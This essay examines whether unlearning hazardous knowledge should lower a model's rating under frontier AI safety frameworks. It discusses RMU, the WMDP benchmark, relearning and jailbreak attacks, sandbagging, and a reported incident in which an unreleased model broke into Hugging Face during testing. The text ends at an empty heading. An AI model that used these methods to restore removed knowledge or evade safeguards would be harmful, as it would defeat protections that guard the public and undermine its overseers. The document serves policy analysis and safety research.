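# Should machine unlearning of hazardous knowledge count toward staying below AI capability thresholds?

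## Capability thresholds, unlearning and the question of credit

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. Researchers first studied it as a way to delete personal data. More recently they have applied it to knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, which makes it relevant to the rules AI developers use to decide how closely to guard a model.

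Suppose a developer trains a language model and tests its knowledge of biology. The developer's experts have set the threshold at 60 points, the score at which they think a model could give someone with basic scientific training serious help towards a known biological weapon. The model scores 72. After engineers apply unlearning, it scores 35 on the same tests, and it can still write code and explain cell biology to students. The company's published policy requires strong protections for releasing a model above the threshold, but only ordinary ones for a model below it. Both scores are accurate, so the company has to choose which one determines the protections. If it chooses 35, it gives itself *credit* for the unlearning, meaning that it treats the model as below the threshold because of something it did to lower the model's capability.

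### Frameworks, thresholds and safeguards

A safety framework is a document a developer publishes to link its models' dangerous capabilities to the protections they need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) dates the first ones to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. The Forum is an industry body whose members include those two companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. By mid-2025 more than a dozen developers had frameworks. The documents began as voluntary, but they have since become a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, an AI policy research centre.

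A framework works through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can give novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can use connected equipment to complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate complete operations against reasonably well defended targets. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar biological threshold and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. Models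 have started to reach these levels. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

These thresholds are not test scores, so somebody has to decide which results would amount to "meaningful help". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes this as one of the most challenging parts of the work. Some developers compare against human experts. If a novice working with the model still falls well below expert level on a key technical task, they take this as evidence that an important barrier to misuse remains. Others rely on expert judgement with a safety margin. Benchmarks such as WMDP, a multiple-choice proxy for hazardous knowledge introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), provide part of the evidence. The 60 points in the invented case represent an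 uncertain judgement of this kind.

A safeguard is a measure that limits the harm from a capability the model has. A company can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can add a classifier, a separate program that scans requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It can also use access control, which restricts who may use the model and for what.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (June 2025) describes a typical framework as having two stages. In the first, the developer assesses the model's capabilities to determine whether it has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer moves to the second stage, which involves applying mitigations (the Forum's broad word for protective measures), testing how well they work, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release or further training. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI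 Frameworks* (2026) keeps the same order for hacking risks.

The stage at which a measure is counted matters a good deal for the question of credit. At the second stage, the developer must examine how well the measure holds up under attack and what risk remains with it in place. Counting the measure at the first stage can make the second stage unnecessary. In the example, a score of 35 means that no threshold has been crossed, so the developer never starts the demanding part of the framework.

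### What unlearning changes, and what it leaves

What a language model has learned is stored in its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Unlearning adjusts them again. Engineers start from two collections of material, usually called the forget set and the retain set (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026, in *Position*). The forget set is the material whose influence they want to remove, such as papers on making a pathogen more dangerous. The retain set is the material on which the model should go on performing as before. One of the simplest methods, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set rather than reduce it. Other methods overwrite the targeted knowledge with different content, or change how the model internally organises and accesses it.

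Machine unlearning originally had a narrower purpose, which was to protect privacy. Under the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR), a person can ask a company to delete their data. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that deleting the record from a database is not enough if a model memorised it during training. Unlearning offers an approximate remedy, and they consider privacy its most viable use because engineers know exactly which records to remove.

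Nobody can draw up such a list for the ability to help with a biological weapon. That ability may rest partly on a few plainly dangerous documents and partly on a great deal of ordinary microbiology, which the model needs to help vaccine researchers. Barez and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a deleted capability by recombining harmless knowledge it has kept. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly distinguish privacy methods, which remove the influence of particular examples, from safety methods, which start from a small number of examples and try to remove a whole kind of behaviour, including instances not in the forget set. They add that this makes success hard to define as well as to measure.

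Unlearning for safety must also withstand people who try to recover the knowledge. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of data, which companies routinely do for legitimate reasons. A relearning attack uses fine-tuning, often brief, to restore unlearned knowledge. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a handful of examples was enough. Knowledge can also be recovered without fine-tuning, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery of supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. Because of results like these, Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish *removal* of a capability, after which no one can draw it out, from *suppression*, after which someone who finds the right method still can.

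Evaluators use fine-tuning too. Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance, by prompting it carefully, giving it tools or training it further. Without that effort, a low score may reflect only a poor test. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was preparing to let anyone download, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The researchers trained it on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing, and on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice break-ins with a hidden target. They compared the resulting model with others and found that it did less well than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below High in biology.

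With an unlearned model, that procedure and a relearning attack can be the same training run. If a tester fine-tunes the invented model for an afternoon and its score rises from 35 to 70, the tester may have measured what the model could do all along, or may have turned a safe model into a new and more dangerous one. Much of the disagreement about credit is over which interpretation is right, and how much data and computing the tester can use before the second becomes more accurate than the first.

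Two related techniques are easier to classify than unlearning. The first is refusal training, in which developers show the model examples of dangerous requests and teach it to decline them, leaving the knowledge in place. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current safety training changes surface behaviour without altering the underlying capability, and a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo it. If a model scores badly on a biology test because it refuses to answer, the score doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge, and testers try to get past the refusals.

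With data filtering, developers remove hazardous material from the training data before training, so the model never learns it. A model can still infer some of what is missing from what remains, and a user can supply the missing material in a prompt. But a filtered model has no earlier, higher score. The developer tests the only version that exists, and the result goes straight into the first stage. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. That confidence may be premature. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, yet they restored what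 filtering had removed from their largest protein model for about $80 of computing time.

Like refusal training, unlearning happens after the model has learned the material, and further training may reverse it. But its stated goal is to produce a model without the knowledge, which is also the goal of filtering.

### Why the two stages do not settle it

The Frontier Model Forum classifies unlearning and data filtering as "capability limitation mitigations". This label makes it unclear which stage unlearning belongs to. Developers apply mitigations in the second stage, after a model has crossed a threshold, but limiting a model's capability changes what they measure in the first stage.

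Taken literally, the Frontier Model Forum's testing guidance also supports both scores. *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends assessing a model that is the same as, or very similar to, the one the developer will deploy, including its key fine-tuning, which gives 35 points. It also recommends keeping "low-refusal" versions for testing, perhaps with extra training in the capabilities of concern, because safety training masks abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach. That points towards 72, or whatever score a competent tester can recover.

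For refusal training, a tester can follow both recommendations by taking the model the company plans to release, removing the refusals, and measuring its capabilities. Companies now do this routinely. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, covers a variant that OpenAI supplied without any biological safeguards. An unlearned model has no obvious equivalent, because unlearning changes the weights and can't be switched off like a classifier. The closest equivalent is the copy saved before unlearning, but people disagree about whether that is the fair one to test.

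In *Frontier Mitigations*, the Frontier Model Forum lists unlearning under "exploratory methods" whose effectiveness remains uncertain. It warns that fine-tuning on small datasets may reverse the effect with relatively modest effort, and that a model may regenerate the missing knowledge from related material. It adds that developers rely more heavily on measures that act after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably. This was the industry's own assessment in mid-2025, and it is a reason not to trust any particular unlearned model without further tests. However, it leaves open what a company should do if an unlearning method proved robust.

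### What hangs on the answer

Capability thresholds most visibly affect release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at High in biology needs robust safeguards against misuse before the company may deploy it externally. At Critical, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. For the lower of its two biological thresholds, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from them, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and continual attempts by its own testers to get past the safeguards. These measures cost money to build and run. Classifiers also add computing cost and delay, and they sometimes block a doctor or a student with a legitimate question. A company that could count a score lowered by unlearning would save much of that expense.

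The company might also relax its security for the weights, and that mistake could be hard to repair. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune them without any classifier in the way. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers whose models reach its biological thresholds make a strong argument against catastrophic harm from theft as well as from ordinary use. If the knowledge is merely suppressed, a below-threshold rating would weaken protection for weights from which a thief could recover it. The 72-point version may also remain on the company's servers after the 35-point version has gone on sale, and OpenAI requires security controls for a High model while it is still in development. Full credit for the released model would not by itself justify weaker protection for the stored one.

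The rating matters even more for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change. The developer cannot enforce a classifier on someone else's computer or recall the weights, so the rating may decide whether the model is released at all.

A company can also err by refusing to count unlearning that really does remove the capability. It will then spend effort guarding against help the model cannot give, and its users will face needless restrictions. The company would also have less reason to fund unlearning, though it could still present the technique as one of several safeguards at the second stage.

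There are three main positions. The first gives unlearning full credit. The developer rates the model it will actually release, which scores 35 and is therefore below the threshold. The second gives no credit at the capability stage. The developer rates the model as it stood before unlearning, when it scored 72, and unlearning counts only later, as a safeguard whose strength the developer must demonstrate. The third makes credit depend on the least data, computing, money and skill needed to bring the model back up to 60. The developer may use the lower score only if the people the threshold is meant to stop could not meet those requirements.

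## The case that a model with the knowledge removed is below the threshold

The case for full credit is that a threshold concerns what a model can do, and the model that can do harm is the one people can use. In the invented case, a novice who wants help with a pathogen gets the 35-point model. The 72-point copy helps nobody outside the company as long as it stays on the company's servers, so a rating of 72 would describe a model that no customer will use. Similarly, under OpenAI's current testing policy, testers try to approximate the full capability that an attacker could extract from the "deployment candidate", the version the company means to release.

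A second argument is that unlearning resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to find wording that works, and can keep trying with little effort. A model without the knowledge cannot give the answer, whatever the prompt. Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues made this argument in *The WMDP Benchmark*, the 2024 paper that introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method. In announcing the paper, the Center for AI Safety, which led the project, said that existing safeguards teach a model to suppress or refuse hazardous knowledge, while unlearning removes it. If so, unlearning reduces the capability that a threshold measures, whereas refusals and classifiers only restrict who can use it.

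Developers also routinely shape their models' capabilities, without objection, by choosing how much computer code and medicine to include in the training data and which websites to leave out. Testers rate the resulting model. Suppose one company leaves a body of virology out of its training data and gets a model that scores 35. Another trains on the same virology, removes it by unlearning, and also gets 35. If the two models give the same help to everyone who can reach them, different ratings would penalise the second company for removing the virology after training on it rather than leaving it out. Developers already count training that raises a model's score after the main training run, so ignoring training that lowers it seems arbitrary.

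A model that has had its virology knowledge removed is comparable to one that never learned virology only if the removal worked, and it may still hold some of that knowledge. The argument also leaves out that a rise in score is better evidence of a gained ability than a fall of the same size is of a lost one. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may only have been asked in the wrong way.

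The last argument is that credit would give companies an incentive to remove hazardous knowledge. Unlearning takes engineers' time and, as the results below show, removes some of the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Without credit, a company would accept these drawbacks on top of the expense of classifiers and access controls, and would have little reason to fund research into removal. This is reasonable, but a company would earn the credit through a lower test score, and a method that merely hides knowledge also lowers the score. Credit would reward real removal only if testers could tell the two apart. Some developers may also not want to remove the knowledge. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI expects some of AI's most transformative benefits to come from science and engineering, including from capabilities it tracks as dangerous.

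### How Li and colleagues built the test

All of this depends on having a method that removes knowledge and a way to check that it has done so. When Li and colleagues began, developers kept most of their tests for dangerous capabilities private, and each test covered only a few specific routes to harm. Outside researchers had no common target for unlearning. To fill this gap, the team published 3,668 multiple-choice questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

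Publishing such a test is risky because good questions about weapons could help someone build one. Li and colleagues therefore separated general science, which a model should keep, from truly hazardous information, which they would not print, and drew their questions from the knowledge in between. This knowledge includes precursors, close neighbours and components of the hazardous information. For example, research on enhancing existing pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones, and the team expected that unlearning the first would remove much of the second.

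Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They first set out how an attacker might proceed in each field. In biology, the steps ran from the initial idea through design, construction and testing to release. In cybersecurity, there were four stages, beginning with gathering information about a target and ending with keeping control of a machine after breaking in. They then wrote questions an attacker might face along the way, favouring offensive knowledge so that unlearning would do less damage to biosafety and other protective work. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

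The team separately screened the questions for sensitive information and dropped any that an expert flagged. For biology and chemistry, two further specialists judged each question. Lawyers helped the team assess the publication against US export controls. The screening removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test of especially hazardous knowledge.

The team argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a high score does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into the steps a weapon requires. This supports the full-credit position, which needs only the first inference. But that inference is only probable, and the gap between answering questions and giving practical help is a separate problem.

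### A method built for closed models

Li and colleagues had in mind a setting where the developer keeps the weights and users send and receive text through an interface. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a copy of the model through the interface, which a malicious customer could use to add hazardous knowledge. The provider would run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, immediately before serving the copy, to remove any hazardous knowledge the customer had added or restored.

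The researchers proposed a second channel for people with a legitimate need. The provider would verify the identity and purpose of virologists and security professionals, then give those it approved the original model under strict guidelines. Everyone else would get the unlearned model. Full credit for unlearning fits this arrangement well if the developer rates the public version at 35 and the restricted version at 72, and gives the restricted version all the protections that the higher rating entails.

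The researchers presented unlearning as one part of a wider effort against misuse. Advocates of full credit go further and infer that a model that has undergone unlearning should be rated below a capability threshold.

### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

The method is called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU changes the model's weights so that hazardous text produces activations the later layers cannot use, while ordinary text produces almost the same activations as before.

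The engineers keep two copies of the model. One is frozen and serves as a reference, and the other is the one they change. They choose a fairly early layer and draw a random direction **u**, a list of numbers with length one, which stays fixed throughout. They then multiply **u** by a number *c* to get a target some distance out along that direction. For text from the forget set, the method penalises the changed model for every bit of distance between its activations and the target:

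$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{t}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2\right]$$

Here *M*(*t*) stands for the activations at the chosen layer for token *t*, and *n* is the number of tokens in the passage. The double bars denote the length of the difference, and 𝔼 denotes an average over passages. Training reduces this quantity, which drives the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point.

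On its own this would probably wreck the model, because nothing would hold the rest of its knowledge in place. So a second term compares the changed model with the frozen one on text from the retain set:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{t}\left\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|^2\right]$$

This term is zero when the two copies treat ordinary text identically, and it grows as they drift apart. The full loss adds the two, with a weight α on the second:

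$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

For Zephyr-7B, the smallest of the three models in the main tests, the researchers set *c* to 6.5 and α to 1,200. If the activations on hazardous text started at zero, the forget term would be 6.5 squared, or about 42. A squared drift of 0.035 on ordinary text, multiplied by α, would add the same amount to the loss. Training therefore allows the activations to change a lot on hazardous text but very little on ordinary text.

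The engineers updated weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, which saves memory and time. To unlearn two fields at once, they alternated between biology updates and cybersecurity updates. The forget set for biology consisted of the scientific papers on which the test questions were based, and the one for cybersecurity came from documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They did not train on the questions because they wanted a method that removes a whole area of knowledge from a limited sample of it. For the retain set they used general text from Wikipedia. They had also collected ordinary biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, since similar text tended to reteach the model some of the unlearned material. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the benefit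 would justify the damage to general ability.

An earlier version of the method, called CUT, steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Further experiments showed that the direction made no difference and that performance depended on making the activations on hazardous text very large. The later version uses a random direction and performs equally well. This makes it harder to describe the method as removing knowledge. The loss does not refer to any particular fact about a pathogen or a computer, so a model could satisfy it by recognising hazardous text early on and scrambling its own processing of it.

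### Scores before and after

The researchers applied RMU to three openly available models. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on the two hazardous fields and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects. It also gives each model's score on MT-Bench, which measures conversational quality.

| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge, before and after | Conversation, before and after |
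|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Yi-34B's biology score fell from three correct answers in four to a little better than guessing, while its general knowledge score fell two points. The drop in cybersecurity was smaller, partly because the models' scores were lower to begin with. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The one that lowered the biology score furthest, to 43.8, also lowered the general knowledge score by seven points and the conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43, leaving a model of little use.

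General averages hide the damage to neighbouring subjects. Yi-34B's score on the MMLU virology questions dropped from 57.2 to 22.3, slightly below chance, and its computer security score dropped from 84 to 46. College biology fell only from 88.9 to 84.0. The virology and security questions are introductory, and the team acknowledged that RMU unlearns too much. Under a full-credit rating, a medical student would have a model that cannot answer basic questions about viruses, unless the student qualified for the restricted version.

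Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored about as well on the 122 private questions as on the public biology questions, and afterwards it scored about as badly on both. This is some evidence that RMU did more than spoil the model's answers to the published questions, although both sets were written through the same process and had the same form.

A model can get a multiple-choice question wrong because it lacks the answer or because it has the answer and fails to give it, so Li and colleagues ran further tests. In the first, they trained a linear probe, a very simple program that predicts the right answer from a model's activations. They trained it on half the questions and tested it on the other half, at every layer. The probe did only slightly better than chance, and the researchers concluded that RMU does more than superficially mask the information.

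They also tried a jailbreak, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question, each reworded so that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. They then ran an automated search for a string of characters that would get past the refusal. The attack succeeded against the original model in fewer than 50 steps. Against the unlearned model, it produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a single high-end processor. One would expect this result from a model that lacks the knowledge. But the test covered only two questions and one kind of attack, and a model with scrambled activations would produce gibberish whether or not the knowledge survived deeper in its weights. Later researchers attacked RMU with a wider range of methods and had more success.

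In the fine-tuning test, the researchers applied RMU to Mistral-7B, another small open model, and then trained it on the cybersecurity forget set until it stopped improving. Its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They stated that RMU cannot prevent this and does not address the risk of relearning in open-weight models. They also conceded that a method which changes only three layers perhaps obscures knowledge more than it unlearns it. They did not think these limits undermined the intended use, because a company that keeps the weights can always apply unlearning as the last step before serving the model.

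That answer is sound within its limits. If only company employees can change the weights, an outside attacker can use only prompts and the company's fine-tuning service. Because the company applies unlearning after both training and fine-tuning, the remaining question is whether prompts alone can extract the knowledge, and the two-question jailbreak is weak evidence that they can.

### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

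OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is a precedent for this kind of credit. It gave each model two ratings in every area of risk, one before mitigations and one after, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations for both. For the first rating, testers would use the most capable versions they could produce, including ones fine-tuned for the misuse in question. For the second, they would test the mitigated model, again looking for the worst case they knew of.

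The second rating, given after mitigation, decided whether OpenAI could release a model. It would deploy only models rated medium or below, and continue developing only those rated high or below. The first rating, given before mitigation, governed security. A model rated high at that stage needed hardened protection against theft, whatever its later rating. If 60 points marks the high level in the invented case, OpenAI could have deployed the 35-point model but would still have had to guard its weights as those of a high-risk model. This is a careful version of full credit, because unlearning counts only where the unlearned model is the one people can access.

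OpenAI's list of possible mitigations included "redacting training data", alongside refusals and restricting deployment to trusted users. The list did not mention unlearning, but OpenAI's hypothetical examples show that it was willing to lower a model's risk rating when the model lost an ability. In one, a model with extensive supporting software can buy server space on its own before mitigation but fails to do so afterwards, and its autonomy rating falls from medium to low.

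The scheme went further than the case for full credit requires, because it also let refusals lower a model's rating. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this totally inadequate. He argues that safeguards usually work when a tester just asks a dangerous question, but users can get around them with a jailbreak, so a good score after mitigation shows little. The criticism is slightly unfair to the scheme, which did call for worst-case testing of the mitigated model, but it fully applies to refusals. A defender of credit for unlearning can accept it and reply that a jailbreak can't extract knowledge the model lacks, provided the knowledge is really gone.

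Scoring all mitigations together was also odd because restricting a model to trusted users doesn't change the model, so the same evaluation gives the same result before and after. A rating that combines access restrictions with changes to the weights no longer describes capability.

### Separate reports for capability and safeguards

OpenAI abandoned the paired ratings in April 2025. It renamed the old scorecard the Capabilities Report, which covers whether a model has crossed a threshold, and added a Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and how well they work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both. OpenAI also dropped the low and medium levels and said that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. The company evidently expected to manage most risk by putting safeguards on capable models.

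A refusal can no longer lower the capability rating, since testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses. Whether unlearning can lower it is less clear. The model under test is still the deployment candidate, and an unlearned model that never refuses still scores 35. The advisory group could conclude that it has not reached High and recommend no further action. But OpenAI also wants testing to match the access that attackers will have, and its example is fine-tuning a model whose weights it will release. Testers would then retrain the 35-point model before anyone rated it. On this reading, the current rules allow unlearning to count for a closed model but may not for an open one. They also require a new review if the company changes how people can use a model, for instance by letting customers fine-tune it, and its earlier reports no longer apply.

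Under OpenAI's rules for safeguards, unlearning could also count at the second stage. One claim a developer may make there is "robustness", meaning that malicious users cannot elicit the capability they need. OpenAI's example is a model modified to refuse harmful tasks and resist jailbreaks, but a model modified to lack the knowledge would also fit the definition. For the separate danger that a model might act harmfully on its own, OpenAI accepts a lack of the relevant capability as a possible safeguard. The company therefore treats inability as a reason not to apply a threshold in one place and as a safeguard in another, and it does not say in these passages which description applies to an unlearned model.

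In its 2026 documents, OpenAI leans towards judging the risk that remains after protections. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, explains how it meets the laws in California and the European Union. The framework sorts capabilities into tiers, the second of which repeats the definition of High in biology almost word for word, and OpenAI decides on release by weighing the residual risk with safeguards in place. The section on safety mitigations names neither unlearning nor data filtering, and the tools it describes are mostly for monitoring a model after launch. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. That practice puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a developer whose model scores 35 would have to explain why the earlier score of 72 gives no reason for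 doubt.

OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but on August 18 it announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI thought the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building. In late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its use of safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. Its summary of *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, mentions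 model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring, none of which removes knowledge. OpenAI once came closest to giving full credit for removing knowledge, but its stated efforts have since gone into containing capable models.

### What full credit takes for granted

The case rests on two assumptions, the first being that a low score means the knowledge is absent. Developers have good reason to doubt this even for ordinary models. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts and tools may bring out more later. Stein-Perlman objects that a threshold needs an upper bound, and suggests adding a safety margin for the improvement that better testing might bring. For an ordinary model, a developer might estimate that margin from how much new techniques have added in the past.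 The unlearned model scored 72 before unlearning, so its margin could plausibly be as large as the whole 37-point drop. To justify a smaller margin, the developer needs evidence about what is left in the weights, which RMU's probe and jailbreak tests were early attempts to supply.

If a model performs worse in tests than it would in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging, the company requires testers to find a method that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on its capabilities. An unlearned model whose knowledge is hidden from both testers and customers is not sandbagging in this sense, but it presents the same difficulty to whoever has to rate it.

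The other assumption is that nobody will retrain the model. A company can enforce this on its customers by controlling its fine-tuning service and repeating the unlearning on each fine-tuned copy before serving it. But developers also keep training their own models after release, and an update meant to improve a model's general biology could bring back part of what unlearning removed. The company would then need to renew the rating with every significant update. If the weights are stolen or openly released, the company loses control over retraining. Someone could then retrain the model using only the forget set, which was enough to recover Mistral-7B's cybersecurity score.

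## The case that unlearning is a safeguard and should not lower the score

On the opposing view, when a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer has to examine how people could misuse the model and whether its protections would stop them. A reversible change to the weights should not exempt the model from this examination, because the examination needs to cover whether the change will last. In the invented case, the company would record 72 and present unlearning as one of its safeguards.

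Under this rule, the company could still release the model and rely on unlearning, as long as it showed that the unlearning worked. Supporters can also point out that wrongly treating the threshold as crossed is the less serious mistake, because the company pays for tests and classifiers it did not need. If it wrongly treats the threshold as uncrossed, it may release a model that can help with a weapon, and it will have little reason to look for the error.

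The argument relies largely on a comparison between unlearning and refusal training. Brief fine-tuning can undo either one, and testers already remove refusals before they measure capability. If unlearning, like refusal training, leaves the knowledge in the weights, testers have the same reason to disregard it.

### Anthropic's testing rule of 2025

Section 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, comes closest to putting this position in writing. It required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold, even with improvements that a moderately resourced group could make after training. If Anthropic could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed one.

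For the elicitation part of that demonstration, Anthropic's testers were to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and therefore test models "without safety mechanisms (such as harmlessness training) that could obscure these capabilities". They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, expert prompting and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. At a minimum, they would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Anthropic also left a safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing, or altered it through the company's fine-tuning service, and made it cross the threshold.

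The text names harmlessness training, which teaches a model to refuse, but not unlearning, so applying the text to unlearning is an interpretation. The interpretation is reasonable because "such as" marks harmlessness training as an example, and the danger of theft applies to any protection a thief could train away. But a defender of full credit could answer that unlearning doesn't obscure anything if it really removes knowledge, and the wording alone does not settle that dispute.

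Two other requirements in the same section matter more. Testers had to consider realistic fine-tuning whichever copy of the model they started from, so if an attacker could easily bring the 35-point model back to 60, Anthropic could not have made the required showing. Anthropic also had to explain why its tests gave the results they did. A company that knew unlearning had produced the score of 35 would have had to say so, and then argue that the score reflected a missing skill.

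Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic came close to treating a loss of capability as a safeguard. If the stronger protections a model needed were not ready, the company could use interim measures, such as switching to a less capable model in a particular domain. That resembles serving an unlearned copy while treating the original as over the threshold. But if interim measures were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. It did not say whether an unlearned copy would qualify.

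### A strong argument in place of the rule

Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has no rule about testing models without their safety mechanisms, but Anthropic does recommend in it that developers make a strong argument against harm from use and theft. For the lower biological threshold, that argument has to cover individuals and relatively small teams, and for the higher one it will probably also have to cover well-resourced groups working with stolen or modified weights. Anthropic says it found specific lists of controls too rigid for future models and now prefers to set out what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should address.

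A developer could cite the score of 35 in such an argument, and a critic could reply with the fine-tuning results. Anthropic does not say which score should decide the rating. In the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months, it must discuss both whether its models have crossed the thresholds and how much risk remains after mitigations. A company that must discuss both has less to gain from moving unlearning from the mitigation assessment to the threshold assessment.

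Anthropic's rules therefore no longer contain the clearest support for the no-credit position. They still give it some support, because an argument about theft is weak if it leaves out what a thief could do with the weights afterwards.

### Google DeepMind's assessment before mitigation

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates the two stages more sharply. The company defines its critical capability levels as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. An "inherent" risk assessment covers what the model could contribute to without appropriate mitigations. If the model has reached a critical level, a "residual" assessment estimates the risk that remains with mitigations in place. The framework treats safety fine-tuning as a mitigation, so refusals belong to the residual stage.

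Google DeepMind's framework does not name unlearning, but for examples of safeguards it cites the company's research paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper classes unlearning as "capability suppression" and lists it among the measures for deployment. It also advises developers to put an upper bound on risk by testing models whose capabilities mitigations have not suppressed. Together, these passages amount to the no-credit rule, because unlearning suppresses a capability and the developer should therefore test the model without it. This supports the rule more firmly than Anthropic's wording does, but it comes from a paper cited in a footnote, and Google DeepMind has not committed to it.

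The framework's definition of a model supports the same conclusion. Google DeepMind counts two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, which is true of the 72-point and 35-point versions. When it decides whether to reassess a later version, it looks for new or increased capabilities, so it would have no reason to reassess a version that had only lost some.

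The other reading is still possible, because Google DeepMind sometimes uses "model" to mean a single version, and it applies some mitigations during training, before a model reaches any critical level. A company that unlearned the virology before its first formal assessment could claim that 35 was the model's inherent capability. To prevent this, a framework would have to require that the assessment cover the model as it was before unlearning, whenever the unlearning took place.

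### How a developer would judge unlearning as a safeguard

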